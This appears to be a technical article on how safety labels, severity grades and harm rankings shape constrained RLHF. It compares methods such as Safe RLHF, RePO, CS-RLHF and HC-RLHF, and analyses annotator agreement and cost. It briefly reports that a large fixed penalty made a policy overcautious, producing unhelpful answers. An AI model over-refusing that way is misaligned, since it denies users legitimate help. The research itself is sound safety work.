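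These grades measure how completely a response fulfils a harmful request, not how severe the harm is. Well-written abusive messages would get a 5, and a half-finished plan to poison the reservoir might get a 3. A reward based on these grades would then favour D over C.

*TRACE* (Garg, Yu and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar substitution without any safety training of the language model. It changes the model's internal activations while the model generates text. It groups activation patterns into 800 "concepts" and gives each one a harm score, with larger edits for higher scores. The score depends on how often the concept appears in responses labelled harmful, so a pattern found only in insults could outrank one that occurs in poisoning plans and also in safe answers about water treatment. With the edits, the success rate of harmful requests to Qwen3-8B fell from 87.3% to 30.6% on one benchmark,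 while refusals among originally safe responses rose only from 24.8% to 25.4%. This comparison with an unedited model shows that the edits work, but it doesn't show whether scaling them by harm score is better than making them all equal.

### Do cost models learn severity without grades?

Some evidence suggests that grades add less than the water-company example implies. In the comparison with human safety grades described earlier, the cost model of Ji and colleagues gave higher costs to less safe responses, even though it was trained without severity grades. If labels and harmlessness preferences already produce a cost that rises with severity, a developer may not also need to collect grades.

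This is plausible, because harmlessness annotators rank unsafe responses against each other. An annotator who directly compares C with D provides the same order as the grades. So grades add a missing order mainly for developers who have only binary labels and helpfulness preferences, as in SafeDPO.

The comparison leaves much unresolved, though, because it covers safe and unsafe responses together, and any model that separates the two groups will show some trend. The safety grades also came from a separate rating exercise, not from the dataset's three severity levels. A response may get a low safety grade because it is obviously unsafe, even if it would cause little harm, and a cost model's score can also reflect obviousness. Even if the cost model orders responses correctly, neither labels nor rankings would lead it to put D fifty times as far above zero as C, if the developer wants that.

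*PKU-SafeRLHF* already has the data for a better test. Comparing only unsafe responses would show whether the cost still rises from minor to severe, and comparing only pairs from the same prompt would also remove the effect of the topic. To test whether grades improve a policy, a developer could train it twice on the same data, once with a separate penalty for each grade and once with a flat penalty. The developer would need to tune the flat penalty until both policies produce unsafe responses equally often. Otherwise, the graded version might reduce severe harm only because its penalties are larger overall, in which case a higher flat penalty would have done the same.

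## Does a limit on average harm mean the same thing under each form?

A limit on average cost, $\mathbb{E}[C(x,y)]\le d$, restricts a different quantity under each form of annotation. If unsafe responses have a cost of 1 and safe ones a cost of 0, the average is the probability of an unsafe response, so $d=0.05$ allows one unsafe response in twenty. If the cost is a severity weight, the average is expected severity. A limit of 0.1 then allows minor harm (weight 1) in 10% of responses, or severe harm (weight 10) in 1%. If the cost is a score that a network learned from rankings, the average has neither meaning. The score's zero point is arbitrary unless labels fix it, and even then no annotator has judged that a response scoring −4 is twice as safe as one scoring −2.

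### Two examples

Suppose 90% of a model's responses have a learned cost of −2, the other 10% have a cost of 5, and zero correctly separates safe responses from unsafe ones.

| Cost | Safe responses (90%) | Unsafe responses (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned score | −2 | 5 | −1.3 |
| 0/1 cost | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Rectified score | 0 | 5 | 0.5 |

The model meets a limit of zero on the learned score, although one response in ten is harmful. The rectified score replaces negative values with zero, so safe responses no longer offset harmful ones.

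If safe responses score −2, a limit of zero on the average allows up to 29% of responses to be harmful with a score of 5. If training lowers the safe responses' scores to −10, the same limit allows 67%. A developer can choose a stricter limit $d$, as Dai and colleagues did in their later rounds, but any fixed $d$ permits more harm as the safe responses' scores fall.

In the second example, one model causes minor harm in 10% of its responses and another causes severe harm in 2%. All their other responses are safe.

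| Cost | 10% minor harm | 2% severe harm | Lower average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0/1 cost | 0.10 | 0.02 | severe-harm model |
| Weights: safe 0, minor 1, severe 10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | minor-harm model |
| Weights: safe −2, minor 1, severe 10 | −1.70 | −1.76 | severe-harm model |

The second model has lower average harm under binary labels because it has fewer unsafe responses. The first has lower average harm under severity weights, as long as severe harm counts more than five times as much as minor harm. The last row keeps these weights but gives each safe response a value of −2, as a learned score might. The second model then has the lower average again, because it has more safe responses.

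### Safety compensation

Peng and colleagues call this offsetting "safety compensation". They demonstrated it with three sets of training prompts, chosen so that Alpaca-7B's average cost was above zero on one, near zero on another and already below zero on the third. On the third set, the model met the limit even though nearly half of its responses were unsafe.

Further training under Safe RLHF's average constraint did little to make this model safer, because the Lagrange multiplier falls while the average is below the limit. At the end of training, about a third of the responses in each batch of 128 were still unsafe, compared with a few per batch under the rectified method described below. The researchers repeated each run with five random seeds. They picked prompts that would make compensation visible, so the experiment doesn't show how common compensation is on ordinary prompts.

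Their remedy, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), returns to the requirement that every response have a cost of at most zero, which SafeDPO also starts from. Write $[z]_+$ for the larger of $z$ and zero. A rectified cost is never negative, so its average is zero only if no response has a positive cost. The strict requirement therefore becomes

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\lambda\ge 0}\ -\mathbb{E}[R(x,y)]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\!\left(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[[C(x,y)]_+\big].$$

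The weight $\lambda$ is no longer an ordinary Lagrange multiplier. No policy can push the average rectified cost below zero, so nothing ever lowers $\lambda$. After each batch, RePO applies

$$\lambda_{k+1}=\min\big\{\lambda_k+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[[C(x,y)]_+\big],\ \lambda_{\max}\big\}.$$

The cap $\lambda_{\max}$, which was 15 for Alpaca-7B and 80 for a Llama model, keeps the penalty from growing too large. It also turns the strict limit into a finite penalty. At $\lambda=15$, a cost of 5 lowers a response's reward by 75, while a cost of 0.01 lowers it by only 0.15.

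In practice, RePO splits each batch at a cost of zero. It trains on the safe responses for helpfulness alone, and on the unsafe ones for both helpfulness and lower cost. The position of zero matters more than it does under an average limit, because a small shift can move a response from one group to the other. RePO therefore needs safety labels, or grades with a chosen cut-off, to locate zero. Rankings remain useful among unsafe responses, but RePO doesn't reward safe responses for being safer, so its penalty doesn't favour an answer with guidance over a bare refusal.

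### How well did RePO work?

Peng and colleagues used the public Safe RLHF reward and cost models for both training and evaluation. They also had GPT-4o judge safety on a different mix of prompts. The Llama-3.2-3B policies started from a version of the model fine-tuned on Alpaca's instruction data.

| Policy | Change in reward | Average cost | Safe (cost model) | Safe (GPT-4o) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
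| Alpaca-7B | – | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| with Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| with SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| with RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | – | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| with Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| with SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
| with RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

The Safe RLHF version of Llama shows how low-cost responses can offset unsafe ones in an average. Its average cost is almost seven below the limit, yet the same cost model rates 23% of its responses unsafe.

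RePO had the highest share of safe responses on both models. The comparison with Safe RLHF doesn't isolate the effect of rectification, although Peng and colleagues treat it as if it does. For Alpaca-7B, they compared RePO with a published Safe RLHF model that another group had trained. For Llama, they trained both versions but used a learning rate 2.5 times as high for the RePO policy. RePO also reached a lower *average* cost on both models, which suggests that stronger training for safety explains part of the gain. GPT-4o's figures are an independent check, but they don't measure safety alone, because GPT-4o was also told to give higher scores to responses that followed the user's request.

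### Rectifying the average instead of each response

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* also uses a rectified penalty, but applies it after taking the average:

$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)]-\lambda\,\big[\mathbb{E}[C(x,y)]-d\big]_+,$$

with a fixed $\lambda$ and, in training, the usual KL term. The penalty disappears once average cost reaches $d$, even if many responses are harmful. In the first example above, the average of −1.3 would carry no penalty under a limit of zero.

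The water-company prompt shows how much the order of the two operations matters. Its four responses have the same costs and rewards as before: the complaint procedure (cost −3, reward 1), refusal (−1, 0), abusive messages (1, 2) and the poisoning plan (5, 4). The reference probabilities are equal, $\beta=1$ and the limit is zero. The table gives the probability that the best policy gives each unsafe response.

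| Penalty | $\lambda$ | Abusive messages | Poisoning plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rectified average | 1 | 21% | 25% |
| Rectified average | 5 | 21% | 25% |
| Each response rectified | 1 | 40% | 5% |
| Each response rectified | 5 | 1% | under 0.01% |

When the average is rectified, any $\lambda$ above about 0.45 gives the same policy as the Lagrangian method, because 0.45 is the multiplier at which average cost meets the limit. The penalty is then zero, so raising $\lambda$ further has no effect. If each response is rectified instead, a larger $\lambda$ continues to reduce harm.

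The CS-RLHF cost model reduces compensation in another way. Its costs are probabilities learned from binary labels, so a safe response can't receive a large negative score. If the probabilities are well calibrated, their average estimates the share of unsafe responses. The limit on the average then has to be much lower than the boundary for a single response, because with costs close to 0 or 1 and a limit of $d=0.5$, up to half of the responses could be unsafe.

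CS-RLHF uses the average, on the expectation that a worst-case limit on every response would make training brittle. RePO, though, optimises the average of all violations, not the single worst one. By Jensen's inequality, $\mathbb{E}\big[[C-d]_+\big]$ is never smaller than $\big[\mathbb{E}[C]-d\big]_+$, so rectifying each response before averaging gives a penalty at least as strict as rectifying the average.

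CS-RLHF does use this stricter version to select among finished responses. It generates ten candidates per prompt and picks the one with the highest $R-\lambda[C-d]_+$. On 80 prompts, a human expert judged 76 of the selected CS-RLHF responses safe, compared with 49 from Safe RLHF using the same kind of selection. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the selection rule, because the policies and scoring models also differed.

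### What the CS-RLHF bound guarantees

The theorem behind the fixed penalty says that the best policy exceeds the limit by at most $\varepsilon$ if $\lambda\ge R_{\max}/\varepsilon$, where $R_{\max}$ bounds the size of the reward. The argument is short. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy that meets the limit, $\hat\pi$ the best policy under the penalty, and $v$ the amount by which $\hat\pi$ exceeds the limit. Since $\pi^*$ has no penalty and $\hat\pi$ does at least as well overall,

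$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[R]-\lambda v\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[R],\qquad\text{so}\qquad v\le\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[R]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[R]}{\lambda}.$$

If rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, the numerator is at most $R_{\max}$, which gives the stated bound. The theorem also allows negative rewards down to $-R_{\max}$, but its proof doesn't cover them. With negative rewards, the numerator can reach $2R_{\max}$, so $\lambda$ has to be twice as large. The KL term used in training adds $\beta$ times the KL divergence of $\pi^*$ to the numerator.

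With rewards from 0 to 10, keeping the excess below 0.05 requires $\lambda\ge 200$. At $\lambda=30$ the bound allows an excess of 0.33, a third of the cost scale. Actual violations may be much smaller, as in the water-company example, where the best policy meets the limit exactly. But the theorem applies to the exact best policy and the learned cost, so it doesn't cover incomplete training or errors in the cost model.

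The developers compared a $\lambda$ that varied between 3 and 10 during training with a $\lambda$ fixed at 30. With the varying $\lambda$, nearly half of the previously unsafe responses to jailbreak prompts moved to the safe side of the safety boundary. With $\lambda$ fixed at 30, every response was on the safe side according to the CS-RLHF cost model, but many had low rewards because the policy had stopped producing useful answers near the boundary.

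This is evidence of a trade-off between safety and helpfulness, but it doesn't show that a fixed $\lambda$ is better than an adaptive one, since the fixed value was also at least three times as high. The results appear only as scatter plots, with no number given for the loss of helpfulness. In theory, once $\lambda$ is large enough for the best policy to meet the limit, raising it further changes nothing. If a $\lambda$ of 3 to 10 was already enough, the extra caution at 30 must come from the training process, where large penalties can make the policy much more cautious than the limit requires.

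*Certifiable Safe RLHF* lists separating the cost model from the penalty as future work, but an appendix reports a first test in which human evaluators judged responses from policies trained with each combination of the two.

| Cost model | Training method | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Lagrangian | 64.0% | 59.2% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed rectified penalty | 70.3% | 63.0% |
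| CS-RLHF | Lagrangian | 75.3% | 65.6% |
| CS-RLHF | Fixed rectified penalty | 93.6% | 90.3% |

Changing the penalty alone raised the share of safe responses by six points, changing the cost model alone raised it by eleven, and changing both raised it by almost thirty. The prompts came from the developers' own collection, and the appendix doesn't give their number. Since both training methods have the same best policy when $\lambda$ is large enough, the 18-point gap between the last two rows is probably due to how each method was tuned or how quickly it reached the limit.

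### How sure is the developer that the average meets the limit?

Even a correct average limit applies to all the prompts a model might receive, whereas a developer can test only a sample. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, present a method called HC-RLHF that accounts for this sampling error. It sets aside some prompts for a final test and trains a policy on the rest under a deliberately strict constraint, which adds a multiple of the costs' standard deviation to their average. It then scores the policy's responses to the reserved prompts and calculates an upper confidence bound on average cost,

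$$\bar C+t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt m},$$

where $\bar C$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the $m$ test costs and $t$ comes from Student's t-distribution. If the bound is above the limit, the method returns "No Solution Found" instead of a policy. The chance of returning a policy whose true average breaks the limit is then at most $\delta$, provided that the sample mean is roughly normal and users' prompts resemble the test prompts.

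The guarantee covers only the average, so safe responses can still offset harmful ones. The model from the first example, with 10% harmful responses, has a mean of −1.3 and a standard deviation of 2.1. With 1,000 test responses and $\delta=0.1$, the upper bound on the mean is about −1.2, so the model passes. More test data would only increase the developer's confidence that the average is negative.

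HC-RLHF trains its cost model on harmlessness preferences alone. Chittepu and colleagues deliberately left out the label terms in the Safe RLHF loss, which they regarded as an artificial way to spread the costs apart. Without those terms, the method can show with 90% confidence that average cost is below zero, but the zero point is arbitrary. Binary labels would fix this by letting the limit apply to the share of unsafe responses. If annotators labelled 1,000 test responses and found 20 unsafe, the same formula would put that share below about 2.7% with 95% confidence.

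In 30 trials with Qwen2-1.5B and $\delta=0.1$, HC-RLHF never returned a policy that broke the limit. If the true failure rate were 10%, 30 trials without a failure would have a 4% chance, so the result supports the guarantee, although the limit, zero, may have been easy to meet. In one trial at each of five limits with Llama-3.2-3B, HC-RLHF met all five, the lowest being −12, while Safe RLHF failed at −9 and −12. GPT-4 rated HC-RLHF's response as more harmless on 46 of 100 prompts and Safe RLHF's on 29.

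Another kind of guarantee controls expected risk without a separate confidence level. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) contrasts it with high-probability bounds like the one in HC-RLHF, which are more conservative but protect better against an unlucky sample. The paper's method can also make an existing model safe enough to deploy by rejecting some of its outputs, whereas HC-RLHF can only certify or withhold the policy it has trained.

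### Limits on the worst responses

A developer who worries about rare, serious harm can limit the upper tail of the cost distribution instead of its average. A common measure of that tail is conditional value at risk (CVaR), which at the 90% level is the average cost of the worst tenth of responses. In the first example, CVaR is 5, while the overall average is −1.3.

With binary labels, CVaR gives no information beyond the share $p$ of unsafe responses. At the 90% level, CVaR is the average cost of the worst 10% of responses, which for 0/1 costs is $p/0.1$, up to a maximum of 1. With severity weights of 1 and 10, it is 1 for the model with 10% minor harm and 2 for the one with 2% severe harm. For the worst 2% of responses, the average costs are 1 and 10. Measuring tail risk therefore requires severity grades with chosen weights, or a learned cost whose size reflects severity.

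Some methods build tail risk into the objective instead of setting a limit. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) adapts this approach from general reinforcement learning. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes risk-averse RLHF as maximising the average reward over the worst fraction of responses. This objective has no threshold, so it doesn't need labels to set one, but it can't guarantee that harm stays at an acceptable level.

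Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, do set a constraint, in a method called RAD. It compares the cost distribution of the trained policy with that of the reference model. Let $Q(q)$ be the cost that a fraction $q$ of responses doesn't exceed. RAD requires

$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\big[Q_{\mathrm{ref}}(q)-Q_{\pi}(q)\big]_+\,dq\ \ge\ \kappa,$$

where $w$ sets how much each part of the distribution counts. Equal weights cover the whole distribution, and CVaR weights cover only the worst tenth.

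The formula includes improvements but not deterioration, so lower costs on safe responses can again offset higher costs on harmful ones. Suppose the reference model has a cost of −2 for 90% of responses and 5 for the other 10%, and the trained policy lowers the first cost to −14 but raises the second to 8. With equal weights, the left side is $0.9\times 12=10.8$, which satisfies the experiments' requirement of $\kappa=10$ even though the harmful responses have become worse. With CVaR weights, the left side is zero and the policy fails. RAD guarantees lower tail risk only if such deterioration disappears, which Chittepu and colleagues say usually happens near the end of training.

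The RAD experiments trained Qwen2.5-3B on *BeaverTails*. The reference model had an average cost of about zero, yet the cost model rated only 55% of its responses safe. Safe RLHF, with a cost limit of −10, raised this to 93%, and RAD with CVaR weights raised it to 97%. The CVaR version had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF but a lower cost in the worst tenth of responses. A comparison of average cost alone would therefore have favoured Safe RLHF, even though it produced more unsafe responses. The CVaR version was also less helpful according to the reward model. RAD with equal weights reached only 92% safe responses, no better than Safe RLHF.

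These figures come from the cost model used in training. On HarmBench, a separate set of harmful prompts, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the CVaR version won 28.6% of comparisons with Safe RLHF, lost 24.9% and tied the rest. The win and loss rates varied by about seven or eight points across three seeds, so this difference could be due to chance. Two versions that gave extra weight to the tail without ignoring the rest of the distribution did somewhat better. One won 30.4% and lost 20.7%, and the other won 28.0% and lost 19.9%.

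Chittepu and colleagues describe a plain ranking loss for RAD's cost model, but also say they followed Safe RLHF's procedure, so it is unclear whether they used safety labels. Without labels, harmlessness preferences leave a separate unknown constant in the costs for each prompt. Because the constraint compares the trained model with a reference model, adding the same constant to every cost doesn't change it, but adding different constants for different prompts can. Prompts with large constants fill the worst tenth for both models, even if their responses are harmless, and improvements on other prompts then hardly affect the constraint. Labels would put the prompts on a common scale, but they don't record severity, so the worst tenth could still miss the most harmful responses.

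## How reliable is each form, and what does it cost to collect?

Dai and colleagues found that crowdworkers agreed with one another more often when they judged helpfulness and harm separately (69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on "safety") than when they gave a single combined preference (61.65%). Dai and colleagues don't say whether the "safety" figure refers to safe/unsafe labels or to harmlessness preferences. It probably refers to the preferences, because it appears in a comparison of ways to collect preference data. It is also closer to the agreement Ji and colleagues report on harmlessness preferences (60.91%) than on safe/unsafe labels (81.68%) in *BeaverTails*, which used the same annotation scheme.

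The *BeaverTails* figures also weaken the claim that separate judgements make annotators more consistent. Agreement was 62.39% on helpfulness and 60.91% on harmlessness, about the same as for the combined preference in *Safe RLHF*. Dai and colleagues' other evidence for the claim is a check of a tenth of the data, in which researchers approved at least 90% of the separate judgements but fewer than 80% of the combined ones.

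*PKU-SafeRLHF*, the obvious source on severity grades, doesn't report agreement on them separately. It gives one overall figure for each pair of roles, from 82.3% between GPT-4 and the crowdworkers to 88.2% between the project manager and the researchers. Annotators saw GPT-4's suggested labels before deciding, so these figures overstate how often people would agree independently.

### Agreement beyond chance

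Two people who guess at random agree on half of all yes-or-no questions, but on only a quarter of questions with four equally popular answers. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance, then

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

A κ of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. If raters use all levels equally often, raw agreement of 75% on a two-level scale and 62.5% on a four-level scale both give a κ of 0.5.

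The table shows the results of applying the formula to the published rates, assuming that each rate is the probability that two annotators give the same answer and that ties are rare.

| Judgement | Raw agreement | Expected by chance | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe/unsafe label, *BeaverTails* | 81.68% | 50.6% | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness preference, *BeaverTails* | 60.91% | 50% | 0.22 |
| Helpfulness preference, *BeaverTails* | 62.39% | 50% | 0.25 |
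| "Safety", *Safe RLHF* | 66.53% | 50% | 0.33 |
| Helpfulness preference, *Safe RLHF* | 69.00% | 50% | 0.38 |
| Combined preference, *Safe RLHF* | 61.65% | 50% | 0.23 |

The harmlessness agreement rate for *BeaverTails*, 60.91%, is surprisingly low. Annotators are not allowed to rank an unsafe response above a safe one, so two annotators who see the same labels should always agree on a mixed pair, which has one response of each kind. Even if they agreed on all other pairs only by chance, the overall rate would mean that at most 22% of pairs were mixed. With 55% of responses unsafe, random pairing would make 49% of pairs mixed. Responses to the same prompt tend to have the same label, which lowers that proportion. But different crowdworkers also labelled the same responses, so annotators may often have ranked a pair under different labels, which would have turned disagreements over labels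 into disagreements over rankings.

When nearly all responses get the same label, chance-corrected agreement can be low even if annotators almost always agree. If each of two annotators calls 98% of responses safe, chance alone gives 96% agreement, so annotators who agree 96% of the time have a κ of about zero. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), four raters scored how models behaved over simulated conversations. Four of the models never left the lowest stage of one scale. The raters agreed most on these models, but the chance-corrected agreement for them was close to zero or negative.

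### Near misses on a graded scale

Kappa treats a disagreement between "none" and "minor" as seriously as one between "none" and "severe". A weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. It compares the average distance between two annotators' grades with the distance expected by chance:

$$\kappa_w=1-\frac{\text{observed average distance}}{\text{average distance expected by chance}}.$$

The distance between two grades can be the number of steps between them (linear weights) or the square of that number (quadratic weights). Suppose two annotators each grade 100 responses, use each of the four levels 25 times, and give the same grade to 60. Their grades for the remaining 40 responses could all differ by one step, or they could all be disagreements between "none" and "severe".

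| Measure | 40 near misses | 40 extreme disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 60% | 60% |
| Unweighted κ | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Weighted κ, linear | 0.68 | 0.04 |
| Weighted κ, quadratic | 0.84 | −0.44 |

*Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), an evaluation of a chatbot for university policy questions, shows the same effect in real ratings. The unweighted measure was lower than the ordinal one because raters often chose neighbouring scores.

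A weighted κ of 0.68 for grades isn't directly comparable with the 0.63 for binary labels, because changing the weights alone can raise it to 0.84. Converting the grades to safe/unsafe labels and calculating the ordinary κ gives a fairer comparison. If 14 of the 40 near misses are between "none" and "minor", the annotators agree on 86% of the binary labels and κ is 0.63, the same as in *BeaverTails*. So annotators who agree on 60% of grades can be as consistent about the boundary between safe and unsafe as annotators who agree on 82% of binary labels.

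Studies with several raters often use Krippendorff's alpha (α), another chance-corrected measure that also has an ordinal version. Different measures can lead to different conclusions about the same ratings. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports harm ratings with moderate raw agreement, low α and high AC2, which estimates chance agreement differently and in this study counted close ratings as partial agreement. A developer comparing published reliability figures therefore has to check which measure each study used.

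### Can people grade harm consistently?

Agreement on graded harm varies widely between studies. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), annotators rated how harmful models' responses were, and their agreement (α) was 0.804 for text-only prompts and 0.792 for prompts that included images. More than half of the disagreements about one model's responses were over whether a response was a default refusal or "not at all harmful", a distinction that makes no difference to a limit on harm.

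Experts agreed far less in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026). Three experts rated AI responses about mental health on several factors, and their agreement on severity was no better than chance (α = −0.001). Across all factors, only about 27% of the variation in ratings came from real differences between the responses. The experts disagreed most on the items with the highest stakes. Their disagreement was systematic, and the study attributes it to different clinical frameworks.

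These results don't necessarily conflict. Red-teaming produces both flat refusals and plainly harmful answers, and α tends to be high when the responses differ that much. The mental-health experts may have been judging subtler differences. But their results show that expertise doesn't guarantee agreement. Averaging their grades isn't always a remedy either, because if one clinician thinks a response is dangerous and another thinks it is good practice, the average is a "moderate" grade that neither would give.

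### The errors each form invites

The main problem with binary labels is disagreement over what counts as harmful. In the first weeks of *BeaverTails*, researchers and annotators disagreed about whether a factually wrong answer was harmful, and about how a model should discuss topics such as gun control and marijuana legalisation. The researchers rejected every batch for two weeks. Over two months, the annotators' agreement with the researchers rose from 60–70% to 88–92%, largely because the team had split the question into 14 categories of harm, each with its own yes-or-no label.

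The improvement means that annotators learned the researchers' standard, which other people might not share. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their 70 annotators had similar cultural backgrounds. Companies also differ on what counts as unsafe. On the *PKU-SafeRLHF* test data, OpenAI's moderation system was right about 96% of the responses it flagged, but flagged only 5% of the unsafe ones. Ji and colleagues say that its categories at the time of *BeaverTails* omitted some harms their annotators had to mark, such as privacy violations.

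Grades have several boundaries, and annotators can place all of them differently. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, one rater's scores averaged 2.47, while the other three raters' averages were between 2.09 and 2.21. His weighted κ with each of the others was 0.68 to 0.70, compared with 0.91 to 0.95 among the other three. Taking the median of four raters removes most of this kind of offset. If only one annotator grades each response, the offset stays in the data, and the prompts that went to the strict annotator appear more harmful than the rest. An annotator whose standards drift over weeks of work would cause the same error between early and late responses.

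Comparisons avoid this problem. Suppose annotator $j$ perceives every response as more harmful by a constant amount $\delta_j$. For a grade, the probability becomes

$$P(\text{grade above }k)=\sigma\big(C(x,y)+\delta_j-\tau_k\big),$$

so a strict annotator gives higher grades. For a comparison, $\delta_j$ applies to both responses and cancels, just as the unknown shift $f(x)$ did. Comparisons can't locate the boundary between safe and unsafe, but for the same reason they aren't affected by an annotator's general strictness. A developer can also estimate $\delta_j$ and correct the grades, provided that several annotators grade some of the same responses.

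The typical error in a comparison comes from a near-tie. Annotators had to rank even responses of similar safety, and in *BeaverTails* the most they could do was mark the choice as very uncertain. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a cost gap of 1 means that 73% of annotators pick the higher-cost response as more harmful, so two annotators agree $0.73^2+0.27^2\approx 61\%$ of the time, which matches the agreement rate in *BeaverTails*. So the annotators may have been careful but had many close pairs to judge. More votes on a close pair only improve the estimate of how small the difference is.

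### How well do models learn each form?

Annotator agreement limits how accurately any model can predict a single annotator's answer. Suppose a fraction $q$ of annotators give the more common answer to a yes-or-no question. Two of them agree with probability $q^2+(1-q)^2$, while the best possible prediction is right with probability $q$. Averaged over many questions with overall agreement $a$, this gives

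$$a\ \le\ \text{best possible accuracy}\ \le\ \frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}.$$

For the 66.53% agreement in *Safe RLHF*, if it does refer to harmlessness preferences, the ceiling is between 67% and 79%. For the *BeaverTails* labels it is between 82% and 90%. Dai and colleagues tested a cost model after each round of training, and also a unified model trained on data from all three rounds:

| Cost model | Correct ranking | Correct safe/unsafe label |
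|---|---|---|
| First round | 74.47% | 95.62% |
| Second round | 76.07% | 84.54% |
| Third round | 74.17% | 85.88% |
| Unified | 70.44% | 85.83% |

The models were better at classification than at ranking, but the rankings were also much less predictable. The models for individual rounds scored 74% to 76%, close to the ceiling of 79%, so a larger network would have had little room to improve.

The first-round score for labels is above the 90% ceiling, so the test labels must have been more consistent than those in the full *BeaverTails* release. The first-round cost model appears to be the one Ji and colleagues trained on the smaller release, where only one crowdworker labelled each response. Consistent labels from one person are easier to predict, but they may also reflect that person's habits. Scores may have fallen in later rounds because the data collected then was harder.

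Ji and colleagues trained a moderation model on the severity grades in *PKU-SafeRLHF*. They report its precision (the share of its positive predictions that were right), recall (the share of true cases it found) and F1, which combines the two.

| Prediction | Precision | Recall | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Minor harm | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
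| Moderate harm | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Severe harm | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.81 |

The F1 scores exaggerate the gap between labels and grades because F1 falls when a class is rare, and the published rates imply that minor harm made up only about 3% of the test items. Balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of negative cases correctly rejected, doesn't depend on how common a class is. Calculated from the same results, it narrows the gap but doesn't change the order.

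Even so, the model missed more than a third of the severe cases. Since it caught 94% of unsafe responses overall, it probably graded many of these cases as moderate rather than safe. A filter that blocks everything unsafe would still catch those, but a severity-weighted penalty on them would be too small. GPT-4's suggestions may also have made the grades easier to learn than grades people chose on their own.

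### AI judges

Language models now do much of the annotation, and the evidence on their reliability differs by form. Ji and colleagues compared binary safety labels from GPT-4, their own moderation model and human annotators on four language models' responses to 140 attack prompts. The judges agreed more often on responses from the safer models. Chance alone would produce some of this difference, because judges who label nearly everything safe will nearly always agree.

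For grades, *ProactBench* (2026) compared a GPT-5.4 judge with the majority of human raters on a scale of fail, partial and pass, though it tests whether assistants anticipate users' needs rather than whether they are safe. The judge and the human majority gave the same grade to 29 of 45 items (64.4%) and were within one step on 42 (93.3%). On a three-level scale, two judges choosing grades uniformly at random would be within one step 78% of the time. With only 45 items, the exact-agreement rate also has a standard error of about seven percentage points.

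Dai and colleagues had both people and GPT-4 compare the original Alpaca-7B with the model after three rounds of training. They converted the results to Elo scores, in which the gap between two models predicts how often one beats the other. The gaps imply that the trained model would win about 80% of harmlessness comparisons according to people and 82% according to GPT-4. On helpfulness, the figures were 89% and 80%. Similar overall win rates are weak evidence that GPT-4 and people agree on individual pairs, since they could disagree often and still produce similar totals.

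Jiang and colleagues manually checked 100 of the pairs they had kept, which were pairs of model-written safety guidelines rather than responses. The intended order of strictness held for 85% of them (κ = 0.7).

These tests used different judges and tasks, so they can't show which form AI judges handle best. A direct test would have one AI judge and human annotators label, grade and compare the same responses, and then measure how consistent each was. It should also hide the judge's answers from the annotators, unlike the procedure in *PKU-SafeRLHF*.

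### A budget for four responses

Labeling or grading $k$ responses to a prompt takes $k$ judgments, while comparing every pair takes $k(k-1)/2$. Four responses need four labels or six comparisons, and ten responses need 10 labels or 45 comparisons. An annotator who ranks the responses doesn't have to compare every pair separately. Sorting four responses takes at most five comparisons, and the ranking then determines all six pairs.

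Annotators spend more time reading than deciding. *BeaverTails* prompts average 13.6 words and responses 61.4, so a prompt and four responses total about 259 words. If an annotator sees each of the six pairs as a separate task, they read 818 words, because each response appears three times.

Ji and colleagues don't report how long annotation took in either dataset, so the times below assume a reading speed of 200 words a minute, 5 seconds for each label or comparison and 10 seconds for each grade. The wage is $8 an hour, within the $7.02 to $9.09 range that the *BeaverTails* annotators earned.

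| Task for four responses | Words read | Decisions | Time | Wages for 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four binary labels | 259 | 4 | 98 s | $2,200 |
| Four severity grades | 259 | 4 | 118 s | $2,600 |
| One full ranking | 259 | 5 | 103 s | $2,300 |
| Labels and a ranking together | 259 | 6 | 108 s | $2,400 |
| Six separate comparisons | 818 | 6 | 275 s | $6,100 |

In the fourth row, two responses are safe and two are unsafe. The labels already determine the order of the four pairs with one safe and one unsafe response, so the annotator has to decide only the remaining two, and the ranking adds 10 seconds. In practice it would take longer, because people reread responses when they compare them, and in a two-stage procedure they read everything again.

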